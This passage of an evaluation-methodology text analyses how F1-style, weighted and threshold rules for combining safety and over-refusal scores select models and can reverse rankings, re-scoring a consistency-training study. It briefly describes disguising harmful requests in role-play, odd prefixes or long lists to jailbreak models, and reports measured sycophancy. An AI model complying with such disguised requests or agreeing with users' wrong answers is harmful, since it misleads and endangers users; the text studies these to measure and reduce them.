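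Safety gets a weight of 0.44 at (95, 75) and 0.60 at (60, 90), so two models in the same comparison are scored with different weights. The exchange rate changes faster than these weights because a change in either score also changes the weights. The weights are constant if one averages the reciprocals 1/s and 1/h, but this defends the score only if there is a reason to care about reciprocals. Assigning a penalty to each failure doesn't provide one.

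The usual defence of the harmonic mean comes from C. J. van Rijsbergen, whose 1979 book on information retrieval is the source of the F-measure. Van Rijsbergen assumed that a search user might give up one unit of precision for one of recall, but wouldn't repeat the trade indefinitely. That assumption produces equal-score curves that bulge towards the origin. Christen and colleagues point out that the geometric mean gives curves of that kind too, so the assumption doesn't single out the harmonic mean. The same objection applies to safety training, where someone who believes that the lower score should count for more has no obvious reason to choose (h/s)² over h/s.

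Powers recommends informedness instead, which is recall plus specificity minus 1, or s + h − 100 in safety training terms. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) notes that informedness is a linear transformation of the unweighted average of the two rates, so it ranks models exactly as a weighted score with w = 0.5 does. The exchange rate between s and h no longer shifts, but it is fixed at one for one, which also needs a justification.

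### Which configurations each rule can pick

Suppose a sweep gives three configurations with scores of (95, 60), (77, 77) and (60, 95), where the first number is safety. None dominates another. With weight w on safety, (95, 60) gets 60 + 35w and (60, 95) gets 95 − 35w. These are equal at w = 0.5, where both are 77.5, and at any other weight one of them is higher than that. Since (77, 77) gets 77 at every weight, it never has the highest weighted score.

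The F1-style score does pick it, since it scores 77 and the other two models score 73.5. The geometric mean also picks it, by 77 to 75.5. A threshold rule picks it too if the safety floor is above 60 and no higher than 77.

A weighted score has straight equal-score lines, so it can pick only configurations on the convex hull of the frontier, the outline formed by a string stretched tightly around it. No set of weights can pick a configuration in a dent, where the string doesn't touch the frontier. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that every candidate on the hull has some set of weights that selects it.

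Because its contour lines are curved, the F1-style score can pick configurations in shallow dents in the frontier. But if the central configuration scored (73, 73) instead, no weighting of the harmonic mean would pick it. A threshold rule can pick any configuration on the frontier if the floor is set at exactly that configuration's safety score.

The ALLaM results in the Arabic study are a real example. Of the three mixtures on the frontier, 85/15 lies slightly inside the straight line between 95/5 and 90/10, so no weighted score picks it, but a safety floor of 94 does. Its distance from the line is smaller than the sampling error, so this may just be noise, but the rules would still pick different models from these numbers.

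Missing a point in a dent isn't necessarily a flaw in a weighted score. A developer could send half of all conversations at random to the (95, 60) model and half to the (60, 95) model. On average this gives (77.5, 77.5), which beats the (77, 77) model on both scores. If only the average number of failures matters, rejecting (77, 77) is correct. But a user who wants help with something harmful can keep starting new conversations until the less safe model answers, so the mixture may be less safe than its average suggests.

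### What happens when the scale changes

Researchers can put the same results on different scales, for example by rating answers from 0 to 5 or from 0 to 10, or by reporting accuracy with or without a correction for guessing. The choice of scale can change which configuration a rule picks.

Doubling every safety score doubles the weighted score's exchange rate, measured in the original points. The geometric mean's ranking doesn't change, because every result grows by the same factor. The harmonic mean's exchange rate halves. This mean gives more weight to the lower score, and doubling the safety scores raises them relative to the other score, so safety counts for less. A threshold rule picks the same model if the researcher doubles the floor too.

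Adding or subtracting a constant from a score leaves the weighted score's ranking alone but changes the rankings of both curved means. Suppose helpfulness is accuracy on a four-option test, where guessing gets 25%. A model with 60% accuracy has a chance-corrected score of (60 − 25)/0.75, or 46.7. If its safety score is 90, the F1-style rule makes one point of safety worth 0.44 points of raw accuracy when it uses raw accuracy, but only 0.20 when it uses the corrected score. The correction makes sense, since a model that only guesses has shown no ability, but it more than halves the value of a safety point under this rule.

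The spread of scores matters as well as their units. *Swiss-Knife* steers a fixed language model by scoring several possible continuations as the model writes, with separate scorers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Karmakar and colleagues prove that, without normalization, each scorer's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores. The typical standard deviations were 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty, so with equal weights honesty had about 9% of the influence. Switching off all normalization reduced the honesty of the final answers from 0.660 to 0.414 on a scale from 0 to 1, while safety hardly changed.

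The same applies to a sweep. If safety varies by 3 points across the configurations and helpfulness varies by 30, equal weights mostly select for helpfulness. This can be a problem if a point of safety and a point of helpfulness aren't equally valuable. If they are, helpfulness should dominate because the configurations differ more in helpfulness.

Dividing each score by its range in the sweep also makes the choice depend on configurations that nobody would use. Suppose the sweep contains models with (safety, helpfulness) scores of (94, 70), (88, 78) and (70, 80). Safety has a range of 24 and helpfulness a range of 10, so with equal weights (88, 78) wins. If the sweep also includes a broken run that scores (92, 20), the range of helpfulness grows to 60, each point of helpfulness counts for much less, and (94, 70) wins. To avoid this, researchers can fix the ends of each scale before the sweep,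 for example at the guessing rate and the starting model's score.

### How a threshold rule jumps

A threshold rule treats a model just below the cut-off as a failure and a model just above it as a full success. *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses two cut-offs to judge unlearning methods. A method must achieve at least 80% of a reference method's forgetting, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, must fall by no more than 15%.

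In one experiment, researchers removed knowledge of the Harry Potter books from a small Llama model. The table shows three methods that did not use extra data to protect the model's other knowledge. Lower remaining-knowledge scores and higher MMLU scores are better.

| Method | Remaining knowledge | MMLU | Meets both cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.99 | 60.45 | – |
| WGA | 2.09 | 50.40 | No |
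| SimNPO | 6.87 | 51.84 | Yes |
| CALIBURN | 2.29 | 52.17 | Yes |

The rule allows MMLU to fall 15% from 60.45, which sets a floor of 51.38. WGA misses it by about one point, while SimNPO clears it by about half a point. WGA also removed 4.8 points more of the unwanted knowledge, but under this rule that can't make up for the miss. WGA would pass if the rule allowed a 17% fall. SimNPO would fail at 14%, and CALIBURN would fail too at 13%.

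Yang and colleagues also report an overall score, the points of forgetting gained minus the points of MMLU lost. It weights the two equally, and WGA scores higher than SimNPO (27.85 against 24.21). The score is useful for comparing methods that pass both cut-offs, since the cut-offs alone can't rank them.

Percentage cut-offs also depend on which score counts as zero. Guessing would score roughly 25 on MMLU, so the starting model was about 35 points above guessing. The 9-point fall the rule allows is 15% of the raw score but about 26% of the model's advantage over guessing.

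What "80% of the reference" requires also depends on the reference method. For Harry Potter, the reference was gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. It removed all the measured knowledge, so the threshold required 80% of complete forgetting, but it also left MMLU at 24.87, about the guessing rate. For tests of hazardous knowledge, the reference was RMU, which used extra data to protect general knowledge and kept MMLU almost intact. The threshold there required 80% of the forgetting RMU achieved.

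### Deriving weights from the cost of mistakes

A weighted score needs a value for w, and one way to get it is to estimate the harm that each kind of mistake does. Let q be the share of requests that are harmful, C the cost of complying with a harmful request, and R the cost of refusing a harmless one. The expected cost per request is

q × C × (1 − s/100) + (1 − q) × R × (1 − h/100)

Each extra point of safety saves qC/100, and each extra point of helpfulness saves (1 − q)R/100. Minimizing the expected cost is therefore the same as maximizing a weighted score with

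w/(1 − w) = qC/((1 − q)R)

Suppose complying with a harmful request is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, the exchange rate is about 0.1 and w is 0.09. If 5% are harmful, as might happen on a service that attracts abuse, the exchange rate is about 5.3 and w is 0.84.

The best ALLaM mixture differs between these two base rates. Going from 95/5 to 90/10 gains 2.40 points of safety and loses 6.60 of helpfulness, so it is worthwhile only at an exchange rate above 2.75. With this cost ratio, 95/5 is better at a base rate of 0.1% and 90/10 is better at 5%. The switch comes when about 2.7% of requests are harmful.

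Test sets don't supply the base rate, because researchers choose their mix of prompts for other reasons. In *XSTest*, 44% of the prompts are unsafe, which reflects how many examples of each kind its creators wanted, not how often users ask for harmful things. If someone pools the prompts and reports overall accuracy, the mix still acts as a weight. Powers notes that accuracy is the average of the two class rates, weighted by how common each class is. Pooled accuracy on *XSTest* is therefore a weighted score with w = 0.44.

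Test prompts also differ in kind from ordinary requests. Over-refusal tests mostly use harmless requests that look harmful, which are probably a small share of real traffic. Suppose they make up 2% of harmless requests, and the model almost never refuses the rest. A point of helpfulness on the test then represents one-fiftieth as many refusals as the formula assumed. At a base rate of 0.1%, this correction raises the exchange rate from 0.1 to about 5, which favours 90/10 again. A similar correction applies to safety if the test consists of elaborate jailbreaks and most real harmful requests are plain. A developer would have to estimate these shares from a sample of real conversations.

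The seriousness of each kind of error is at least as hard to estimate. Hand and Christen report that doctors find it very difficult to say how much worse it is to miss a disease than to diagnose one wrongly, and that the same problem arises even in finance, where everything has a price in money. For language models, a single C also has to cover everything from a rude joke to help with a weapon.

It may be easier to start from the choice and work out what would justify it. With a base rate of 0.1% and no correction for unusual test prompts, 90/10 is better than 95/5 only if complying with one harmful request is worse than refusing about 2,700 harmless ones. A developer who can't say exactly how many such refusals would be as bad as one harmful compliance may still be sure whether the number is more or less than 2,700.

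The same calculation shows the relative weight an F1-style score gives to the two kinds of error. Near the 95/5 mixture, its exchange rate is about 0.79. At a base rate of 0.1%, that matches the view of a developer who thinks complying with a harmful request is about 790 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. At a base rate of 5%, it matches the view of a developer who thinks it is only 15 times as bad. Using the same score for both services means accepting both ratios.

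### Reasons to use each rule

The F1-style score is convenient when researchers have many runs to rank and no particular deployment in mind. Li and colleagues trained 108 configurations that varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the batch size (the number of examples per step). They measured over-refusal on 60 of these and picked the one with the highest F1-style score, then used its settings to compare ways of choosing training data. Their stated aim was a good balance between safety and over-refusal, and the score let them pick a configuration automatically, without having to argue for particular weights.

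The chosen configuration had the lowest learning rate and the smallest batch size in the sweep, so a better setting may lie outside the range tested. Christen and colleagues also warn against tuning hyperparameters on F1 alone, because configurations with very different strengths can get the same score. The F1-style score has the same problem, since it gives both (95, 60) and (60, 95) a 73.5.

A better argument for the harmonic mean is that it penalizes blanket refusal. With w = 0.8, a model that refuses everything gets a weighted score of 80, while a model with scores of (75, 95) gets 79. Their F1-style scores are 0 and 83.8, respectively. Karmakar and colleagues give this reason for using a harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty. In their comparison of six methods, MOD had the highest safety score, 0.991, but refused 66.6% of prompts. Its harmonic mean was 0.474, compared with 0.797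 for *Swiss-Knife*.

A plain average of the three scores would also have put MOD last in that comparison, so the result didn't depend on the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean's protection matters most when safety has a large weight or a sweep contains extreme models. A modest minimum helpfulness score gives the same protection and lets the researcher choose how much helpfulness to trade for safety above that minimum.

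The weighted score is the best choice when each failure does about the same harm and someone can defend a range of weights. Its exchange rate is also explicit, so readers can dispute a choice such as w = 0.8, whereas few will work out the rate that an F1-style score implies.

Safety floors suit cases where some level of failure is unacceptable whatever the benefit. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *SPA* for such floors in high-stakes conversations, such as those about self-harm, medicine or law. They object that fixed weights let a method give up safety for helpfulness, when even a small loss of safety may be ethically unacceptable. Their alternative, "priority alignment", requires a model to reach a set level of harmlessness or honesty before training improves its helpfulness.

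A strict lexicographic rule compares models on safety first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. Huang and colleagues use this order to build training pairs, preferring an answer if it is safer, or if it is equally safe and more helpful. Single answers with coarse ratings can plausibly tie, but whole models rarely do, so a strict rule would usually pick the safest model even if it led by only 0.1 points and its helpfulness were terrible. Their formal definition avoids this by allowing an "acceptable" level of safety instead of the best achievable one, which makes it a threshold rule.

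To compare finished models, Huang and colleagues also report a weighted score in which harmlessness counts 5, 10 or 20 times as much as helpfulness. Even at 20, enough extra helpfulness can make up for a loss of harmlessness, so the score is a weaker standard than the priority they argue harmlessness should have. But reporting three weights lets readers see whether the result holds across that range.

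Repeated attacks are another reason to set a high floor. Suppose an attacker tries 20 different jailbreaks, each with an independent 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If each has a 1% chance, that falls to 18%. Raising safety from 95 to 99 therefore prevents many successful attacks, while raising it from 60 to 64 prevents almost none, because the attacker nearly always succeeds either way. Real attempts aren't independent, so the exact figures will differ. But against a persistent attacker, a point of safety can matter more near the top of the scale, where the F1-style score gives it the least weight.

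## When the picking rule can reverse a ranking

If changing the picking rule changes which model a developer picks from one method's sweep, it can also change which of two methods comes out ahead. Whether it can depends on the scores in both sweeps, and anyone who has all the scores can check by comparing pairs of models, without first choosing a rule.

Suppose methods A and B each have three configurations. The table gives their scores under two of the usual rules.

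| Method | Safety | Helpfulness | F1-style score | Weighted score, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 72 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| A | 92 | 80 | 85.6 | 89.6 |
| A | 80 | 88 | 83.8 | 81.6 |
| B | 95 | 70 | 80.6 | 90.0 |
| B | 88 | 87 | 87.5 | 87.8 |
| B | 70 | 96 | 81.0 | 75.2 |

B wins on the F1-style score, 87.5 to 85.6, but A wins on the weighted score, 92.8 to 90.0. Changing the safety floor can also reverse the ranking. With a floor of 90, A wins because its most helpful eligible model scores 80 on helpfulness and B's scores 70. With a floor of 85, B's (88, 87) model becomes eligible and B wins, 87 to 80.

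### When no rule can change the winner

If for every configuration of B, some configuration of A is at least as safe and at least as helpful, then A's set of configurations "weakly dominates" B's, in the terminology of *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003). A's best score is then at least as high as B's under any metric that never falls when either safety or helpfulness rises and the other stays the same.

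To prove this, let b be the configuration of B that scores highest on the metric. Some configuration a of A weakly dominates b. Raising safety from b's level to a's doesn't lower the metric, and neither does then raising helpfulness to a's level, so a scores at least as high as b. A's best configuration scores at least as high as a, and therefore at least as high as b.

All the usual rules meet the condition. This includes a threshold rule, as long as it ranks every model that misses the threshold below every model that meets it, because extra safety can make a model eligible but not ineligible.

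Some plausible metrics fail the condition. For example, a researcher who wants balance might average the two scores and subtract the gap between them. This metric gives a model with scores of (80, 80) an 80 and a model with scores of (90, 80) a 75, although the second model is safer and just as helpful.

The proof also requires both methods to use the same metric for picking models and reporting results. Rescaling each method's scores by the range of its own sweep violates this, because the same pair of scores then gets a different value depending on which method produced it.

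Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, prove a closely related result for classifiers, which they plot by hit rate and false alarm rate. The hit rate corresponds to the safety score, and the false alarm rate to 100 minus the helpfulness score. They also allow random mixtures of two classifiers. To win under every rule, A then needs only a convex hull that covers B's configurations, even if B has a model in a dent in A's frontier.

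### When each method can win

Now suppose B has a configuration b that no configuration of A weakly dominates, and the safety floor is b's own safety score. Any configuration of A that meets the floor is at least as safe as b, so it must be less helpful, or it would weakly dominate b. B therefore wins under this floor, by default if no configuration of A meets it.

In *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) use the general form of this result to study engineering designs that trade off goals such as low volume and stiffness. Any design on the frontier can be selected by optimizing one goal while requiring every other goal to be met at least as well as that design meets it.

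In the example, no model in A matches or beats B's (88, 87) on both scores, so B wins when the floor on the first score is 88. No model in B matches or beats A's (98, 72) on both scores, so A wins when the floor is raised to 98.

Together, the two results mean that A ranks level with or ahead of B under every such rule exactly when A's configurations weakly dominate B's. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) makes the same point about choosing between policies. If we know only that higher scores are better, we can prefer one policy to another only when it dominates. When two frontiers cross, no formula can rank the methods neutrally, so whoever ranks them has to defend a particular trade-off.

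However, the converse shows only that some rule favours B, and it may be a rule that nobody wants to use. B's (70, 96) wins with a floor of 70, but a developer who would never release a model that fails on 30% of safety items can ignore that win. If both sweeps keep only models that score at least 90 on safety, A has (98, 72) and (92, 80), and B has (95, 70). A now weakly dominates B, so every rule that meets the condition favours A among the remaining models. Agreeing on a modest minimum can therefore settle a comparison even when people disagree about how to choose among the models that meet it.

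Checking for dominance takes one comparison for each pair of configurations, or 729 for two sweeps of 27, but it requires the scores of every configuration. Zitzler and colleagues prove that, in general, no fixed number of summary scores, each computed from one set alone, is always enough to tell whether one set is better than another. One number per model isn't enough even to compare two models, because a higher number could mean either that one model dominates the other or only that the formula gives more weight to the objective on which that model does better.

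### A reversal when one method dominates

A ranking can also reverse when the frontiers don't cross. Suppose A has configurations (96, 80) and (90, 90), and B has (94, 78) and (80, 79). A's (96, 80) beats both of B's configurations on both scores, so A should win under any sensible rule.

The F1-style rule picks (90, 90) from A, with a score of 90.0, and (94, 78) from B, with a score of 85.3. A wins on the F1-style score, but if the researchers report only safety, B appears to win by 94 to 90. A also had a model that would have scored 96 on safety, but the rule didn't pick it.

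Reporting both scores for each picked model helps only partly. Readers would see (90, 90) against (94, 78) and conclude that B is safer and A is more helpful. They couldn't tell that A also produced a model that is both safer and more helpful than B's pick.

A small change to the selection metric reverses the safety result. With a weighted score, A's pick switches from (90, 90) to (96, 80) when the weight on safety passes 0.625, while B's pick remains (94, 78). B would therefore have the higher safety score if the researchers selected with a weight of 0.60, and A would if they used 0.65.

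### How to tell what caused a reversal

Crossing frontiers are the only cause of a reversal that better experiments can't remove. A reader can detect them by plotting both sweeps, or by comparing every pair of configurations to check whether each method has one that nothing from the other weakly dominates. The picked models alone aren't enough evidence, because in both examples the F1-style rule picks a safer model from one method and a more helpful model from the other, although the frontiers cross only in the first.

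A gap in one method's sweep can make the two methods' curves appear to cross. In the first example, A has no model between 80 and 92 on safety, and B's (88, 87) falls in that gap. If one more run of A had scored (89, 88), A would have won on the F1-style score by 88.5 to 87.5, and with a safety floor of 85 by 88 to 87. A reversal may be due to such a gap when the winning model falls between two of the other method's models that are far apart.

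A straight line between A's two neighbouring models gives a rough estimate of the missing runs' scores. At a safety score of 88, it puts helpfulness at 82.7. A's frontier would have to be more than four points above the line to match B there, which is possible but shouldn't be assumed. Training A at a few settings between the two neighbours would test this directly.

Threshold rules are especially sensitive to gaps, because the model they pick may score well above the floor. With a safety floor of 85, A's pick is 7 points above it and B's is 3. A has probably given up some helpfulness for extra safety that the rule doesn't count. Papers that use a floor should therefore report how far above it each pick scores.

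A mismatch between the selection and reporting metrics should be visible in the description of the experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests asking which metric selected the final hyperparameters, whether safety constraints affected the selection, and whether all methods used the same validation scenarios. If a paper ranks methods by safety but picked the models by another criterion, or doesn't explain how it picked them, the ranking may have the same fault as the second example. Anyone with the full sweep can test this by picking the models again with the reporting metric.

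Large-scale evidence of this problem comes from survival analysis, which predicts how long it will be until an event such as a death or a machine failure. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) set out to compare ten methods on 49 datasets. They tuned each method separately with each of three selection metrics and computed every reporting metric each time. The usual selection metric in this field, the concordance index, measures only whether a model puts cases in the right order. The integrated Brier score measures the error in the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

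Selecting models by Brier score, an error measure, instead of by concordance index reduced the Brier score by an estimated 0.083 for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, but by only 0.001 for a random survival forest, another tree-based method. The concordance index hardly changed for either. A study that selected models by concordance index and reported Brier scores would therefore put XGBoost at a much greater disadvantage than the forest.

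The mismatch also affected predictions of when an event would happen. When Dening and colleagues selected models on either of the other two metrics, the models beat a simple baseline on timing error only about half the time. When they selected on timing error itself, that rose to 72%. The same mechanism applies to safety comparisons, although these are not safety results. Selecting on a metric doesn't protect a quality that the metric doesn't measure, and some methods lose more of that quality than others.

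If the same measurements are used for both picking and reporting, the proof holds even when they are noisy, because it applies to the measured scores whatever produced them. But the proof doesn't cover the true scores or the scores on fresh prompts.

A lead suggests noise if it is small compared with the sampling error or disappears with new seeds. If each score in the first example came from 400 independent prompts, B's 1.9-point lead on the F1-style score would be only about 1.1 standard errors. Noise can also hide dominance. In the second example, (96, 80) beats (94, 78) by two points on each score, so a three-point error in either score could make the frontiers appear to cross.

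### Finding the weight at which two methods swap

If the frontiers do cross, the useful question is where the winner changes. Let (s₁, h₁) be the safer of two models and (s₂, h₂) the more helpful one. Their weighted scores are equal when the weight on safety is

w = (h₂ − h₁)/((h₂ − h₁) + (s₁ − s₂))

The safer model ranks higher only above this weight. For the F1-style picks in the first example, (92, 80) and (88, 87), the formula gives 7/(7 + 4), or 0.64.

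But the methods may swap ranks at a different weight than these two models do, because each method's pick can also change with the weight. Once the weight passes 0.57, A's best model is (98, 72), which ties with B's (88, 87) at 15/(15 + 10), or 0.60. B therefore wins at every weight below 0.60 and A wins at every weight above it. A reader who had only the two published picks would put the change at 0.64.

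We can find every swap by calculating the tie weight for each pair of one A model and one B model, then keeping only the weights where both models are their own method's best and the lead does change. Bachtler (2026) proves in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* that the weights at which a given configuration is best form one unbroken range, ending where it ties with another. This makes each configuration's weights easy to track, although a method with several good configurations can still win over several separate ranges.

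The formula that derives weights from the severity of mistakes also converts a swap weight into a ratio of severities. If 0.1% of requests are harmful and the test prompts represent real requests, A is the better choice only if complying with a harmful request is at least 1,500 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If 5% are harmful, the threshold is about 29 times.

Other rules with an adjustable weight reverse the ranking of A and B at different weights. With a weighted harmonic mean, A overtakes B when the weight on safety reaches about 0.67. A range found for one rule therefore doesn't apply to another.

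### Finding the floor at which two methods swap

With a safety floor, the picks can change only when the floor passes the safety score of some configuration. Sorting those scores and checking the winner in each interval gives a complete answer. For the first example it is:

| Safety floor | A's best helpfulness | B's best helpfulness | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or lower | 88 | 96 | B |
| Above 70, up to 80 | 88 | 87 | A |
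| Above 80, up to 88 | 80 | 87 | B |
| Above 88, up to 92 | 80 | 70 | A |
| Above 92, up to 95 | 72 | 70 | A |
| Above 95, up to 98 | 72 | None eligible | A |

The winner changes three times here, but only once as the weight varies. A's win between 70 and 80 depends on the point (80, 88), which lies in a dent in the two methods' combined frontier. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such points "unsupported", meaning that no choice of weights gives them the highest weighted sum in the combined set.

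A ranking that holds at every weight may therefore still reverse under a floor. If (80, 88) were A's only configuration, B would win at every weight, but A would win with a floor of 75. A researcher who wants to show that a result doesn't depend on the rule should vary both the weight and the floor. With floors between 70 and 80, however, A leads by only one point, and a repeat of the experiment would probably not reproduce that lead.

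### Reporting the range over which a ranking holds

Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, measure a ranking's robustness by the share of acceptable weights that produce it. The same measure can apply to the winner alone. They extend *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (2018), which lets users restrict the calculation to weights they consider reasonable.

In the first example, B wins at 60% of all weights between 0 and 1, but if the reasonable weights run from 0.5 to 0.9, A wins at 75% of them. The share also depends on how one spreads the weights. Chen and Jagadish give equal shares to equal angles between the two weights, which would put B's share of all weights at about 63%. The swap point doesn't depend on either choice, so it is the better number to report when there are only two scores.

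With three or more scores, there is no single swap point, so it is more useful to report the share of weight sets that produce each ranking. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) ranks four automatic safety judges by a weighted sum of three faults. It draws 2,000 random sets of weights, re-ranks the judges for each set, and reports how often each judge takes each place. A comparison of training methods could do the same, but it would also need to re-pick each method's configuration for every set of weights. If it kept the original picks, it would measure only how stable the ranking of those models is.

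Neither kind of number shows which method is better. Chen and Jagadish stress that a stable ranking is robust but may still be the wrong one for the job. If a developer's costs imply a weight of 0.8, it doesn't matter that B wins at most other weights.

Provost and Fawcett start from the costs instead. In one of their examples, a false alarm costs between $10 and $20, a missed case costs between $200 and $250, and negative cases are five times as common as positive ones. The same classifier is best throughout that range, so nobody needs to estimate the costs more precisely. Over a wider range of conditions, three classifiers are each best in part of the range.

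The same check works for A and B. At a base rate of 0.1%, a developer who thinks that complying with a harmful request is 500 to 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one should choose B, because B is better at every value in that range. If the developer's range is instead 1,000 to 3,000, it includes 1,500, where the ranking of A and B reverses, so the developer can't tell which is better without narrowing the range.

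Swap points need error bars too, because a small change in one score can move them. If A's (98, 72) model scored 97 on safety instead of 98, the swap weight would rise from 0.60 to 0.625. One way to estimate the uncertainty is to resample the test prompts many times, pick both models again each time, and record the weight at which the methods swap. This covers sampling error in the prompts, but measuring differences between training seeds requires new training runs.

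A paper can also state in words the range over which its claim holds. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which edits a model's weights to make it refuse certain kinds of request, claims to dominate its rivals only where the model refuses at most 10% of harmless prompts. For the first example, an honest summary would say that A wins at safety weights above 0.60 and B wins below that, and that A also wins with any safety floor above 88 that it can meet. With lower floors, the winner changes twice more, and one of A's wins is by a single point.

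## Published comparisons ranked again under other rules

When a paper publishes separate safety and helpfulness scores, anyone can rank its models again under a different rule. But the table usually contains only the models the researchers picked, so ranking them again changes the reporting metric but not the metric used to select them.

### Consistency training against jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues picked their models with an F1-style score, published both scores for each model, and discussed how this rule affected the results. They compared four ways of teaching a model to refuse harmful requests that arrive inside a jailbreak. They built the training data by hiding harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark in role-play scenarios, odd prefixes and suffixes, or long lists of harmless requests. They kept the cases where the starting model refused the plain request but answered the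 disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to answer a disguised request with the refusal it gave to the plain one. Activation consistency training (ACT) penalizes the squared difference between the numbers the model computes internally for the disguised and plain requests, over the text that both prompts end with. DPO trains the model to prefer the refusal to the harmful response. Fine-tuning on stale data resembles BCT, but the refusals come from an older model (Gemini 2.0 Flash, in the case of Gemini 2.5 Flash).

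For each method, the researchers swept the learning rate and picked the run with the highest harmonic mean of safety on HarmBench and helpfulness on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. They then measured attack success on ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and the share of harmless requests the model answered on XSTest and WildJailbreak. The table shows the average result for each pair of tests for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

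| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Safety | Helpfulness | F1-style score | Weighted score, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.5 | 93.8 | 58.5 | 52.8 |
| ACT | 61.9 | 88.3 | 72.8 | 67.2 |
| Stale data | 87.5 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 87.0 |
| DPO | 94.2 | 73.8 | 82.7 | 90.1 |
| BCT | 94.4 | 75.5 | 83.9 | 90.6 |

Stale data ranks first on the F1-style score. With a safety floor of 90, only BCT and DPO are eligible, and BCT wins because it is more helpful. With a helpfulness floor of 88, only ACT and the untrained model are eligible, and ACT wins because it is safer. DPO can't win under any of the usual rules because BCT dominates it on these averages.

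With a weighted score, the untrained model ranks first up to a safety weight of 0.16, and stale data ranks first from there until BCT passes it at 0.58. If 0.1% of requests are harmful and the test prompts represent real ones, a weight of 0.58 amounts to counting compliance with a harmful request as about 1,400 times as bad as refusal of a harmless one. ACT doesn't rank first at any weight. It does win under the helpfulness floor, but that is only a weak reason to choose it, because 38% of the attacks still worked.

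### What the F1 criterion did to BCT

BCT and DPO both made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse many more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this to using F1 to pick the model, because some BCT settings damaged helpfulness less but gave smaller safety gains.

The F1-style score gives more weight to the lower of the two scores, which before training was safety. At the untrained model's test scores, one point of safety raises the F1-style score as much as (93.8/42.5)², or about 4.9, points of helpfulness, so the criterion rewards a large gain in safety even if helpfulness falls considerably. This ratio falls as safety improves, and at BCT's final scores it is only 0.64. However, the researchers used other tests to pick the model. If it scored higher for helpfulness on OR-Bench than on the final tests, the criterion would have kept favouring safety up to a higher safety score.

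A milder BCT run might have beaten stale data on the F1-style score. With a safety score of 88, it would have needed a helpfulness score of about 84.5 to match stale data. That is almost seven points above the 77.7 given by a straight line between BCT and the untrained model. A score that high is possible, because frontiers often bulge outward, but confirming it would require test scores for the milder runs, and the appendix plot of all the runs shows only validation scores.

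### The other starting models

Irpan and colleagues ran the same experiment on four Gemma models, which are smaller than Gemini 2.5 Flash and have public weights. They didn't test stale data on the two Gemma 2 models. The table compares only the trained models and again averages each pair of tests.

| Starting model | First on F1-style score | First with a safety floor of 90 | Last change of winner as the safety weight rises |
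|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BCT | BCT | ACT to BCT at 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | DPO | DPO | ACT to DPO at 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Stale data | None eligible | DPO to stale data at 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | DPO | BCT to DPO at 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stale data | BCT | Stale data to BCT at 0.58 |

For the first three starting models, the same method wins at every weight above 0.35, so most people would agree on the winner. For the last two, the winner changes at weights that many people might reasonably choose. DPO's win on Gemma 3 27B under the safety floor also depends on exactly where the floor is set. Its safety score is 90.15, and no method would qualify with a floor of 91.

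The paper's main comparison, between BCT and ACT, is much less sensitive to the scoring rule. BCT has the higher F1-style score on all five starting models, and the higher weighted score on all five at any safety weight above about 0.33. Readers can rely on the published answer about which form of consistency training stops more jailbreaks, but to choose among all four methods they need to know the starting model and the safety weight.

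The same paper also reports results on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The safety score is how often the model avoids a wrong answer the user suggested, and the helpfulness score is accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. On each of the five starting models, the method with the best F1-style score also has the best weighted score at every safety weight above 0.42. Most training runs changed MMLU accuracy by only a point or two, so they differed little in helpfulness. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash trained on stale answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model. Its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it also became more sycophantic.

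### How firm the Gemini ranking is

The choice of test matters at least as much as the rule. On XSTest, DPO answered 83.7% of the harmless requests and BCT answered 77.9%. On WildJailbreak, DPO answered 63.8% and BCT answered 73.1%. If the paper had reported only WildguardTest for safety and XSTest for helpfulness, DPO would have beaten the other three methods on both scores and come first among them under every usual rule. On the averages of all four tests, DPO can't come first under any of those rules.

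However, XSTest contributed only 86 prompts and WildJailbreak only 105. DPO's lead over BCT on XSTest is a difference of five answers. Stale data's lead over BCT in average helpfulness is 9.6 points, with a standard error of about 4 points if the errors are independent. Raising or lowering that lead by one standard error moves the swap weight from 0.58 to about 0.44 or 0.66. The safety averages are more precise because they come from 1,068 and 2,040 prompts, although many of these are probably the same request disguised in different ways.

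A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses. To check its labels, Irpan and colleagues labelled some responses themselves. They agreed with the judge on whether a response was unsafe in 91% of 80 cases, and on whether the model had refused a harmless request in 79% of 104 cases. They chose hard cases, where the judge had rated two similar models differently, so agreement on ordinary responses is probably higher. Still, the helpfulness score, on which stale data beats BCT, has smaller test sets and less reliable labels than the safety score.

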